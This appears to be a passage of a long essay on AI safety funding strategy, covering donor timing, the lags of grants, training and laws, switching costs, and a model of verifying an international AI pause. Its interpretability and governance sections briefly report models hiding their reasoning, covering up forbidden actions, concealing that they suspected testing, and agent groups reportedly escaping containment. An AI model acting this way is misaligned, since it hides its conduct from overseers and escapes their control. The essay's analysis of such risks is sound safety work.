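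Very little of the money is explicitly for AI safety. Olson reports that Anthropic will keep its safety research inside the company and intends the fund for other kinds of giving, perhaps to help workers affected by AI. The OpenAI Foundation lists "AI resilience" as one of three initial programmes, but its *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 American nonprofits that provide local services, arts and journalism.

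The four rows add up to about $430 billion, although the valuations come from different dates. If 1% of that total went to AI safety each year, the field would receive $4.3 billion a year, more than twice what Manifund expects its thirteen funders to give in 2026. Even a small share would change the field greatly, but nobody knows whether the share will be 1%, 10% or close to nothing.

### Should small donors give first?

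If a lot of AI safety money arrives, a dollar given afterwards will probably do less good than one given now. Suppose the field's annual spending rises from $2 billion to $8 billion (both figures are invented) and Cook and Corlouer's exponent for research, 0.3, applies to all of it. The value of one more dollar then falls to 38% of what it was. A donor who waited would need to multiply their money by 2.6 to make up for this, which takes about 14 years at a 7% annual return.

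Existing large funders have the same reason to spend quickly. Pollard reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said in July that the funder might grow a lot, partly because "we want to spend faster in response to these trends".

In 2026, before the flotation, someone who works on AI safety communications and policy argued that individuals should give most of their money before the wave of new donors arrives. New donors will at first choose among existing organisations, so whoever pays for a project's first year helps decide which projects those donors can expand later. Researchers and founders also need time to learn the field, and campaigners need years to earn politicians' trust. Some opportunities were about to disappear, such as the November 2026 midterm elections, which have now passed.

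Small donors can also pay for work that large foundations avoid. American charities that take tax-deductible gifts are legally allowed to do only limited lobbying, so campaign groups need donors who will give up the deduction. A group that monitors AI companies is more credible if its money doesn't come from them. The new wealth may not reach such work, in which case the marginal value of funding it won't fall.

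The effect therefore depends on how a grant relates to the later money. If a donor pays for a well-known research group that Anthropic's employees would support in 2027, the donor mostly brings the work forward. That is valuable if time is very short but otherwise may not achieve much. If the donor trains people to assess grants or helps a good organisation get started, the later money makes the early grant more valuable, because those people will have more money to use well. To prepare for more funding, GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by phone, has raised investment to build a supply chain for the $15 phones that many more recipients would need.

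#### Reasons to wait

Seed grants are risky because the money expected to follow them might never come. After FTX's founders began giving heavily to AI safety, people left their jobs to start new organisations. The money then disappeared, and more applicants competed for about as much funding as before. One person who recalled this guessed that perhaps hundreds of people had made career choices they would have regretted without the FTX money. Anthropic differs from FTX, but its share price could fall, or its founders could change their minds about giving.

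The shortage of people who can evaluate grants affects small donors too. One Coefficient Giving employee estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world seriously assess AI safety grants. A small donor without that expertise may fund weak projects, or follow the advice of the same few experts and add little of their own. Coefficient Giving's experience suggests that a lack of evaluators limited grantmaking more than a lack of good projects did. As its technical safety team tripled in size, its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to $140 million in 2025, while the estimated good done per dollar stayed about the same. But this shows only that experts could find more good grants at that scale, and a newcomer might not be able to.

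By late 2027, donors should also know how much money arrived and which areas the new funders neglected. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a typical good grant today is worth 1 unit per dollar. Suppose also that there is a 70% chance that new money arrives and lowers the value of a dollar next year to 0.4, and a 30% chance that the value stays at 1. A dollar saved for a year then has an expected value of 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.58, or about 0.61 with 5% interest. A donor who can find a typical good grant now should make it, but one who can find only grants worth 0.5 should wait, unless the chance that the critical moment comes within the year is more than about 18%.

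For most small donors, this means the quality of the best grant they can find this month matters more than the exact timing of the inflow. Donors who have found a good grant but can't yet sell their shares can sometimes borrow against them. They could also arrange a swap, in which a donor to a different cause pays for AI safety work now and the AI safety donor promises to support that cause later.

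## How long do actions take to have an effect?

The *lag* is the time between spending a resource and its effect on the outcome. Even a donor who borrows against shares to give this month has to wait for the gift to do any good. The lag has five stages: somebody decides to pay for the work, people are hired or trained, they produce something, whoever has the power to use it adopts it, and it affects what happens at the critical moment. The other stages can take longer than the third, but they are easy to leave out of an estimate.

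### How long each stage takes

The best data are on how long grant decisions take. The Long-Term Future Fund, which gave small grants to individuals and new projects, took a median of 29 days to respond to applications between January 2022 and April 2023. The mean over its whole history was 54 days, because a few applicants waited much longer. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, the departing chair blames the delays on growth. The fund made 34 grants in 2020 and 263 in the year to March 2023, and most of its managers worked on it for only three to ten hours a week. The fund is now closing, and EA Funds, its parent organisation, won't publish response times for the successor until it is sure it can meet them.

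Larger grants take longer. In its 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research, Open Philanthropy aimed to answer a 300-word outline within two weeks and to decide within about two months of receiving a full proposal. These targets exclude the time applicants spent writing. Deadlines also add to the wait. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Manifund can make a grant in days, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund closed its 2026 rounds between April and July and planned to announce results between September and November. A project that comes up at a random time waits six months on average for the next deadline if the funder has one a year, or about six weeks if it has four evenly spaced ones.

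Training a researcher takes about a year if the person already has the technical background. MATS's *We build the field of AI safety* describes a mentored fellowship of 10 to 12 weeks, and MATS's *Summer 2025* adds a funded extension of 6 to 12 months for fellows who show promise. The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that 61% of the people who took an earlier extension were working full-time on AI safety within five months of finishing it. That adds up to 9 to 20 months from the start of the fellowship to a job. However, these people had been through a selection process, so the figure is weak evidence about beginners in general. Outreach to teenagers must take years longer. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* thinks short timelines count against outreach to high-school students more than against other capacity-building work.

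There seem to be no good data on how long it takes to found an organisation that does useful work. EA Funds says only that organisations "take time to build". A study that followed a group of new AI safety organisations from their first grant to their first result would be cheap and useful, but nobody appears to have done one.

For production, Open Philanthropy expected a single research project to last between six months and two years.

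The time it takes to pass and enforce a law varies a great deal. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models started to apply a year later. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine the companies that make these models, more than five years after the proposal. California moved much faster with SB 53, its law on the most advanced AI models, which was introduced in January 2025, signed in September and took effect in January 2026. But the governor had vetoed an earlier bill by the same senator, and the process took almost two years if counted from the start of that attempt. These dates don't show when companies first changed what they did because of either law.

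The time from a safety paper to a deployed system varies even more. OpenAI and DeepMind researchers published a method for training AI on human preferences in June 2017, and OpenAI made language models trained this way the default for its customers in January 2022, four years and seven months later. Anthropic published constitutional classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests and answers, at the end of January 2025 and was using them to protect a new model in May. The first method needed years of further research before it worked well on language models, while Anthropic already had a product that could use the second. Both methods reached products, so these cases don't show how often a method never does.

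Suppose a donor pays in December 2026 for a newcomer to develop a way of monitoring AI systems. The method would be in use in early 2028 if the decision took one month, the fellowship was short, the project took six months and adoption was as fast as that of the classifiers. It would be in use at the end of 2034 if the decision was slower, the fellowship was fully extended, the project took two years and adoption was as slow as that of the preference method. Adoption accounts for more than half of the difference, and neither the donor nor the newcomer has much control over it.

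### Discounting for lag

If an action does nothing for safety until it takes effect, and nothing if it takes effect too late, then:

expected value = value if in time × chance that the critical moment comes after the effect

As an invented example, suppose the chance that the critical moment is still ahead halves every three years. It is 50% after three years and 25% after six, which means a 21% chance each year that the moment comes. An action with a lag of L years then keeps a share of its value equal to 2^(−L/3):

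| Lag | Share of value kept |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 89% |
| 1 year | 79% |
| 2 years | 63% |
| 4 years | 40% |
| 8 years | 16% |

An action that takes four years is therefore the better choice only if it is more than about 2.2 times as valuable as one that takes six months (0.89 ÷ 0.40). This ratio depends heavily on the forecast. The slower action would have to be 11 times as valuable if the chance halved every year, but only 1.3 times as valuable if it halved every ten years.

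Slow projects are worth a little more when their lag is uncertain. A project that is equally likely to take one year or seven has an average lag of four years, but it keeps 50% of its value on average, compared with 40% for a project certain to take four years. This is because finishing three years early adds more value than finishing three years late removes. A funder who uses only the average lag will therefore somewhat underestimate the project's value.

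### The latest useful starting date

If people know the date of the critical moment, they can subtract the lag to find the latest useful starting date. Suppose a funder wants companies to face penalties under a new law by the end of 2030. If the law takes as long as the European one, the campaign should have started by autumn 2025. If it takes two years, like California's two attempts together, the campaign can start as late as the end of 2028. The lag includes every stage, so a funder who needs three months to approve the campaign has to begin three months earlier.

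With an uncertain date, the funder has to choose the lowest acceptable chance of being in time, c. In the invented example:

latest start, in years from now = 3 × log₂(1/c) − lag

For a 50% chance of taking effect in time, the latest an action can start is three years from now, minus its lag. An action that takes six months to have an effect can wait until mid-2029, while one that takes four years should have started a year ago. A funder who would accept a 25% chance can start the four-year action as late as December 2028.

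If the critical moment hasn't come by December 2028, a funder who still expects the chance to halve every three years will see the same 40% for a four-year action as today. So an action worth starting before that date is still worth starting then. Seen from now, each year of delay removes 21% of the expected value, but slow work suddenly becomes useless only if the yearly risk rises over time instead of staying constant, or if something else sets a deadline.

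### When slow actions still win

The discount assumes an action is worth the same in every world where it takes effect in time, which is often wrong. Forethought gives several examples of work that matters mostly if AI takes longer. A candidate elected to a state legislature may need ten years to reach a more powerful office. A strong AI safety community in China would take a long time to build, and China is more likely to be a leading developer if fully automated AI research arrives in 2045 than in 2027. Forethought also thinks work to make the future better, rather than prevent an AI takeover, probably achieves most if there are more than ten years left.

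In the earlier example of a six-month action and a four-year action, there is a 49% chance that the moment comes between six months and four years from now, and a 40% chance that it comes later. Suppose that if it comes later, other people would eventually have done most of the six-month action's work anyway, so the action is worth only a fifth of its full value. Its expected value then falls from 0.89 to 0.49 + (0.40 × 0.2) = 0.57. To have the higher expected value, the four-year action now has to be worth only 1.4 times the six-month action's full value, instead of 2.2 times.

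A funder could dispute the figure of one-fifth, especially one who agrees with the commenter on *Broad Timelines* that work for early AI stays useful later. If the quick work kept four-fifths of its value in the later worlds, the slow action would have to be twice as valuable again. This fraction seems more worth arguing about than the exact length of either lag.

An effect can also end too soon. Suppose the quick action is a briefing for an official who will leave office two years after the briefing takes effect, and the slow one is a law that stays in force. There is a 33% chance that the critical moment falls within those two years, when the briefing can help. There is a 40% chance that it comes after four years, when the law can help. The law is therefore the better choice even if the two are equally valuable while they last.

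### Windows that close

Some opportunities end on a date unrelated to the critical moment. An action that takes 14 months to have an effect cannot influence a vote 12 months away, even if dangerous AI is still decades off. The discount should then include another term for the chance that the opportunity is still open when the work is ready.

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act contained no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while the Act was still going through the EU's institutions, and negotiators settled the main terms, including rules for these models, in December 2023. Someone who wanted to use the new public interest in AI to influence those rules had about 13 months. That was enough time for a grant decision and a short research project, but hardly enough to train a new researcher as well, so most of the people who could help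 already knew the subject and the officials.

Some windows open again. An American campaign group that missed the 2026 midterms can prepare for 2028, but it has lost two years, and the winners can act in the meantime. Amending a law after it has passed is usually harder than influencing the draft. Groups can prepare for unpredictable windows by completing the slow stages in advance, for example by writing model legislation and getting to know the officials before there is a bill.

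### The clock in an agreement to pause

A third model by Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, covers another kind of window, which narrows while an agreement between rival countries to pause AI development is working. In the model, two countries stop making their AI more capable when one is six months behind the other. If the follower secretly starts again, the window is the time the leader has to notice and respond before the follower catches up.

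At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, twice its six-month lag. At first, 81% of its progress comes from picking up the leader's methods, but it has fewer left to pick up as it gets closer. Near the end it depends on its own research, which is slow because it has much less computing power than the leader.

But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's other two models. Although an observer would see no change in their AI systems, a follower that cheats later starts from the same level of ability with more chips, so it catches up sooner.

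| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Detections per month needed to deter cheating | Do both countries still gain from the agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

An inspection system that is good enough at the start can therefore become inadequate without getting any worse. If inspectors reliably discover cheating within ten months, the leader is safe from a follower that cheats on the first day, but a follower that starts cheating in month 12 draws level before the inspectors find out. On Gan's figures, discovery within ten months stops being fast enough at around month seven, so an agreement that relied on it would need a review by then.

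Inspectors could work faster, but this costs more. In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep to the pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other doesn't find out in time, and 1.0 if it does. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches about 32%, because 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 is about 2.5. As the time available to catch a cheater shrinks, inspectors need to work harder to keep that chance at 32%. By month 24, monitoring would cost 1.8, which neither country would spend because each gains only 1.5 from the agreement.

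The cost reaches 1.5 in month 18.9, when the window is 6.9 months long. That is the last review at which both countries would agree to continue on these terms. If negotiating new terms took a year, they would have to start by month seven.

The date moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Last review at which both would continue |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
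| Monitoring costs twice as much | No agreement is possible |
| The leader needs two months to restart its programme | Month 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| The leader would get 55% of the control after a race, not 50% | Month 10.8 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | No agreement is possible |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
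| AI takes twice as long to get from automating coding to beating top experts | Month 19.1 |

A two-month delay in restarting brings the date forward by eight months, so agreeing in advance on how to respond may be one of the easiest ways to make a pause last.

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says that no evidence guides the main ones. The payoffs also reflect milder dangers than the rest of the model, in which a race between the two countries carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. If governments believed that figure, the leader would at first prefer to stay paused even after catching the follower cheating. Its threat to restart would become believable only after six months of safety research, and the agreement would then work from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If governments put the chance at 28%, they would have less to gain from a pause, and the agreement would fail almost at once.

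Another assumption is that catching up with the leader counts as winning. In the model, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the leader during a three-year pause, but the leader restarts when the pause ends and still reaches the highest level first. If only reaching that level first matters, the follower gains nothing by cheating, and how long it takes to catch up is irrelevant.

The claim that the window is shrinking is much better supported than the date, since it follows from the growth in computing power. An agreement that also froze each country's stock of chips would remove this cause, though better algorithms could still shrink the window. Plan A's pause is meant to last five years, which in Gan's model would require much cheaper monitoring, better terms at each review or a limit on new chips.

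### Can AI shorten the lags?

AI shortens production most, since it can already write code, run experiments and check algebra, but production is only part of the lag. In a made-up example, a project needs 3 months for the grant decision, 6 for hiring, 12 for research and 9 for adoption. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the total falls from 30 months to about 19, and the share of value kept rises from 56% to 69%. The saving is smaller if the research steps have to be done one after another.

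The same AI progress may also bring the critical moment closer. If the chance that this moment is still ahead halves every two years instead of every three, the faster project keeps 57% of its value, almost exactly the share that the slow one kept when the chance halved every three years.

The other stages depend more on people. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, expects a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and says that without that person the money usually goes unspent. AI could summarise applications and look for gaps in a budget, which might have helped the Long-Term Future Fund's part-time managers. It would help less with persuading a good founder to leave a safe job. If AI makes applications easier to write, grantmakers may also get many more of them.

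Adoption is probably the hardest stage to speed up. AI can draft a bill in an afternoon, but legislators still have to find a majority for it, and officials from rival countries still have to decide whether to trust each other's inspectors. Some of the delay is deliberate. European legislators left two years between the AI Act's entry into force and the first fines for makers of general-purpose models, and faster research would not have shortened that period.

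## What does it cost to change course later?

During a two-year wait for a law to take effect, its supporters may learn that they should have backed something else. They can then move to a better path, but some of what they built for the first one will be useless on the second. The share they lose is called the *switching cost*.

### Why resources get stuck

People who have spent years on one method know its tools and unsolved problems, but much of that knowledge is of little use elsewhere. Organisations can be even harder to redirect. A group founded to write standards for AI companies has attracted staff and donors who wanted that work, and some of each may leave if it starts campaigning for a halt. The field's bet on Anthropic would also be hard to undo, because the researchers, their colleagues and their computing power are all inside one company.

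Promises also make it slower to change course. A funder who has offered someone two years' salary can't fairly withdraw it after six months. If they do, the next good applicant may decide not to leave a safe job.

Shared beliefs are the least visible obstacle to changing course. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that interpretability had become "pretty anchored on some narrow theories of change". One was to understand a model completely enough to rule out deception. If everyone in a field learned the same idea from the same papers, few of them will look for evidence against it.

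Money probably loses the least value when a funder changes strategy, though the funder still has to find new grantees and honour old promises. General skills such as management, programming and clear writing lose somewhat more, because people who have them mainly need to learn a new subject and meet new people. Specialist skills lose more still, and how much depends on how similar the new work is to the old. Political positions usually lose the most, because their value depends on other people believing that the holder means them. A group that campaigned for a halt last year and supports an American national project this year will lose its old allies well before its former opponents trust it.

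The percentages in this table are invented:

| Resource | Share lost in a move | How sure to be before moving |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 5% | 51% |
| General skills | 20% | 56% |
| Specialist skills | 60% | 71% |
| Political positions | 80% | 83% |

The last column assumes that one of two paths is right and that work on the other is worthless. A specialist who switches paths keeps 40% of their usefulness, so switching is better only if the new path has about a 71% chance or higher of being right, which makes it at least 2.5 times as likely to be right as the old one. A donor can justify switching on much weaker evidence.

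### Commit, split or wait

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a field has 100 units of resources and two paths that are equally likely to be right, and will later learn for certain which one is. Moving resources from one path to the other loses 60% of them. The field could commit everything to one path now, split its resources equally, or hold them all in a flexible reserve that loses 10% of its value through delay.

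| Plan | Units left if path A is right | Units left if path B is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit everything to A | 100 | 40 | 70 |
| Split equally | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Hold a reserve | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The split leaves 70 units because all 50 units already on the right path are kept and the other 50 shrink to 20. On average, splitting is no better than committing. But it becomes better if returns diminish smoothly, because the units between 40 and 70 then do more good than the units between 70 and 100. For example, if the benefit is the square root of the number of units, committing gives an average of 8.2, splitting gives 8.4 and the reserve gives 9.5.

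A threshold reverses the ranking of the split and the full commitment. If the right path needs 90 units, splitting resources to be safe always fails, a full commitment succeeds half the time, and the reserve always succeeds.

The reserve's advantage depends on how much the delay costs:

| Loss from delay | Units left in the reserve | Best plan if every unit counts equally | Best plan if 90 units are needed |
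|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | Reserve | Reserve |
| 10% | 90 | Reserve | Reserve |
| 20% | 80 | Reserve | Commit |
| 30% | 70 | All three tie | Commit |
| 40% | 60 | Commit or split | Commit |

With a threshold, keeping everything in reserve is certain to succeed until delay reduces the reserve's value by more than 10%, after which it is certain to fail. Mixing the plans can soften this a little. If delay reduces the value by 20%, a field that commits 50 units to one path and reserves the other 50 will have 90 units if it guessed right and 60 if it guessed wrong. That gives the same chance of reaching the threshold as a full commitment and leaves more after a wrong guess, which would help if the threshold turned out to be lower than expected.

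The paths don't have to be equally likely. If every unit counts equally, a reserve beats a full commitment to the likelier path when:

chance that this path is wrong × share lost in moving > share lost by waiting

In the example, 50% × 60% is 30%, so waiting is worthwhile if it loses less than 30%. If the field were 80% sure of its path, the product would fall to 12%, and a reserve that lost 10% would barely be worth having.

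### When keeping the choice open is worth it

*Option value* is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Economists have studied it mostly for business investments that are hard to undo, such as factories. A standard account is a 1994 book by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, summarises the central result: when the outlook is uncertain enough, a firm should delay an irreversible investment until the uncertainty clears.

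In this invented example, a funder is considering a $10 million laboratory for testing chip-inspection devices. The laboratory could not be resold. It would do $30 million worth of good if governments start negotiating a treaty and none if they don't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Building it now has an expected gain of 0.5 × 30 − 10 = $5 million. If the funder will know in a year whether there will be negotiations, waiting is better, even if the delay reduces the laboratory's value to $27 million. The expected gain from waiting is 0.5 × (27 − 10) = $8.5 million, because the funder builds only if there will be negotiations. Waiting would lose its advantage if the funder could resell the building at full price, or if the year was unlikely to bring any news.

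A deadline reduces option value because the critical moment may come early, before it is clear which path is right. In the example with 100 units, suppose that an unspent reserve and work on the wrong path are both worthless if this happens. An early commitment still has an even chance of being on the right path, so it averages 50 units if the moment comes early and 70 if it doesn't. The reserve averages 0 units in the first case and 90 in the second, so it is the better plan only if the chance of the moment coming early is below about 29%. If success requires 90 units, the limit is 50%, since a full commitment succeeds only half the time whether or not the moment comes early.

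A rival has a similar effect, because someone else may take the prize while the first investor waits. Tan notes that firms may still wait, as in earlier work by Weeds, where two firms racing for a patent may both hold back if the technology is risky enough. In Tan's own model, developers expect the first to build AGI to take nearly everything. If a rival's accident would destroy them too, waiting doesn't protect them from it, and Tan concludes that even a huge shared danger wouldn't make them delay. This conclusion assumes that a developer who holds back doesn't make the accident less likely, which supporters of a negotiated slowdown would reject.

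Funders of safety work usually face less pressure from rivals, because if another donor builds the laboratory first, it still exists. A funder should hurry when rivals are working against the path. Suppose there is an even chance that chipmakers will adopt a design this year that makes inspection impossible, and that a working laboratory would stop them. Waiting is then worth only $4.25 million, and the funder should build now.

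### The call to rethink governance work

In *The Game Board has been Flipped*, published in January, Lintz (2025) argued that recent events had made many AI governance strategies obsolete. Forecasters expected AGI much sooner than before, and Donald Trump had returned to the presidency. OpenAI's o1 model had shown that AI gives better answers if it uses more computing power for reasoning, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had matched it cheaply. Companies planned enormous data centres and seemed likely to keep their best models for internal use. Extinction had almost disappeared from mainstream discussion of AI.

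Lintz thought China was now 3 to 12 months behind America instead of about two years, which made plans that relied on a long American lead look weak and an international agreement look more important. Lintz also thought European and British rules were less likely to influence Washington. Lintz recommended messages aimed at the general public and at conservatives, demonstrations of dangerous AI behaviour, and jobs at the leading AI companies, where outsiders might soon be unable to see what was happening. Some of these moves would be hard to reverse. Since the Democrats might return to power, Lintz warned against alienating the left and suggested that different people work with each side, so that nobody would have to change political position.

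One commenter on the post thought recent evidence already counted against many of its claims. The commenter said that openly available models had moved closer to the best ones, and that researchers inside the companies mostly seemed worse placed to do research than those outside. Lintz replied that insiders would matter most around the arrival of AGI, when companies would be more secretive.

The forecasts have had mixed results. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Lintz predicted something close to this, but expected the main reasons to be commercial advantage and secrecy.

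Lintz also thought that visible accidents would become somewhat less likely if the most advanced models stayed inside companies. Yet in the summer of 2026 the public learned that groups of AI agents built by leading companies had escaped containment and disrupted the internet, according to an MIT Technology Review article summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026). Lintz had also come to think that a national law like the California bill the governor vetoed in 2024 was less likely. By October 2026 people were debating two national proposals, the Frontier Act and a draft by Anthropic, though both were still far from becoming law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, compares the two and finds Anthropic's draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others.

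Lintz was right that people should re-examine their plans, and said at the time that many of the post's conclusions would probably change. Someone who had acted on all those conclusions at once would have gone to the trouble of leaving some kinds of work that looked promising again within two years. Changes in government and public attention often reverse, so they are a better reason to redirect money or generalist staff than to abandon a political alliance or retrain a specialist.

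### Interpretability changes direction

Anthropic's interpretability team changed course more deliberately. For years, it mainly aimed to understand AI models fully by breaking them into parts and explaining how the parts work together. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that over the past year the team had moved towards research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team still does some basic research, including work that describes models' thinking at other levels of detail.

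One reason is that people can learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. To find out why, investigators often need to know the model's reasoning when it acted.

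The team also has better tools for this. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe its internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. In checks before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, their method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely, however, has proved difficult.

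The 18-month limit makes sense if time is short. In the earlier invented forecast, the chance that the critical moment is still ahead halves every three years, so work that takes 18 months keeps 71% of its value and work that takes ten years keeps 10%. The longer project would have to be about seven times as valuable to match the shorter one.

Switching also seems to have been fairly easy, judging by a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. Nanda's team there had spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating a model's internal activity into understandable pieces. Nanda learned little in the first half of that year, when the team mainly measured how well the tool reconstructed the activity. The team learned more once it tried practical tasks. Sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected explanations for a model's behaviour, but simpler methods were better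 at detecting a concept the researchers already had in mind. The researchers' most useful skills, such as working with a model's internals and testing rival explanations of its behaviour, were general enough to carry over to the new work.

But the goal they moved away from may be easier to reach than it looked. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the field had misread its best-known evidence that individual neurons, a network's basic computing units, mix unrelated concepts arbitrarily. Cammarata had helped find one famous example, a circuit in an image model, in 2019, but never saw another like it. In preliminary checks of a modern language model, about 90% of the neuron responses examined had one main function. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, though it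 used different models, tools and definitions.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, where Cammarata also works, supports it. The paper found that neurons' behaviour is predictable and can be described concisely. Others are unconvinced. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

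Anthropic's decision could be right even if Cammarata is also right, because full understanding might still come too late. But it would be a mistake for every team to abandon the older goal of full understanding at the same time. A few people who keep working on it can tell the others if it becomes practical, and Goodfire is already doing some of that work.

### Deciding in advance when to move

Regular reviews, a form of what Ord calls course setting, make it easier to notice that a plan has stopped working. Nanda's team gives open-ended exploration about two weeks, then looks for an objective task that would show whether it has found anything true and useful. A whole organisation needs longer, but it should schedule its reviews while there is still time for the alternative to work. If the alternative takes two years to have an effect and must work by the end of 2029, a review after December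 2027 comes too late.

A field can review its path often without changing it often. If every change loses 60%, a field that changes path twice keeps only 16 of its original 100 units. It also helps to decide before the review what evidence would justify a change, because people who have spent years on a project can usually find a hopeful reading of an ambiguous result.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives an example of a test set in advance. In February, Anthropic gave itself until 1 January 2027 to develop an internal method for finding ways around its filters against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find such weaknesses, and a written comparison would determine whether it did. Anthropic completed the goal in October. Anthropic judged its own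 work, but readers could see the original target and the result.

A team that sets a trigger for changing course also has to decide what it will do when the trigger is met. For example, an interpretability team might decide to move ten people back to the goal of full understanding if researchers can correctly predict a model's behaviour from its neurons in 80 of 100 new cases by the end of 2027. It should also decide what to do if the result is unclear, since the results of Anthropic's tests for dangerous abilities often were. The threshold can be lower for moving money than for moving specialists.

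A field loses least when it changes direction through newcomers, because they have nothing to switch from. A field of 100 specialists that grows by 25% a year can put 25 people on a new path in a year by sending all its recruits there. If existing specialists lose 60% of their productivity when they switch, the field would have to move about 63 of them to get as much useful work. Funders can keep this option open by leaving some money uncommitted and by paying for training that is useful on several paths.

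General capacity has a drawback too, since a generalist is usually worse at any one job than a specialist. If a field is 90% sure of its path and would lose 60% of its capacity by changing course, its expected loss is 10% of 60%, or 6%. A reserve is therefore worth having only if it reduces capacity by less than 6%. Money that earns interest may meet that condition if the critical moment isn't close, but a team of generalists who do every job 20% less well doesn't.

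## How do the reactions of others change what an action is worth?

Most paths to a good outcome need companies and governments to act, and people working on AI safety have little money compared with either. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In September it wrote in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it was on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation, cites an Anthropic projection of a $5.2 billion loss on $4.5 billion of revenue in 2025, which implies costs of about $9.7 billion. On that projection, Anthropic spent about 17 times as much that year as the thirteen funders in Manifund's digest gave in total.

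Political spending on AI is smaller. The Intercept analysed American campaign records and found that the two leading networks of AI super PACs spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). (A super PAC is a group that may spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it acts independently of the candidates.)

Because the funder's own money is a small part of the total, much of what a grant achieves may depend on how others react to it:

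total effect = direct effect + value of the responses it causes

The second term can be negative, and it can be larger than the first.

### Crowding out and drawing in

*Crowding out* happens when one party's effort leads others to reduce theirs. Suppose a funder gives $10 million for research on monitoring AI systems, and a company that wanted this research cuts its own safety budget by 60 cents for every dollar given. The company spends $6 million less, so total spending on safety rises by only $4 million.

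If the company spends the $6 million on chips for capability research, the grant has indirectly paid for faster progress. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on how many firms are competing. The effect on danger reverses above a critical number of firms, where they go from expecting to gain from reaching AGI to racing even though they expect it to leave them worse off.

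Counting only dollars can make crowding out look worse than it is. If the company would mostly have studied how to stop its chatbot from embarrassing it, independent researchers might do twice as much for safety with the same money. Suppose each $1 million is worth 2 units when they spend it and 1 unit when the company does. The $10 million grant then adds 20 units, and the company's $6 million cut removes 6, for a gain of 14.

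Donors can also crowd each other out by holding back in the hope that someone else will pay. Conditional gifts are meant to prevent this. According to Manifund, Jaan Tallinn offered $10 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new way for donors to choose grants together, if other funders matched it. The organisers first expected to give out $15 million to $25 million and now expect about $45 million. Tallinn is also putting at least $5 million into a prize for safety inspections between rival AI companies, and will add one dollar for every two from others, up to $5 million more.

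Early work can also attract others by proving that a project is possible or training people whom later funders will want to hire. A $10 million grant that attracts $5 million from other donors adds less than $15 million in value if those donors would otherwise have spent their money on other safety work. If that work would have been half as useful, the grant adds $12.5 million worth. About $2 million of the Lightcone Commons money came from the Long-Term Future Fund, which was closing and had to spend what it had left anyway. It's also hard to tell how much of the money in a pooled fund is new. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft back a fund of more than £27 million for alignment research, run by the British government's AI Security Institute. The institute doesn't publish how much each company gave, and the companies may have taken the money from their own safety budgets.

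### What is a chance of influence worth?

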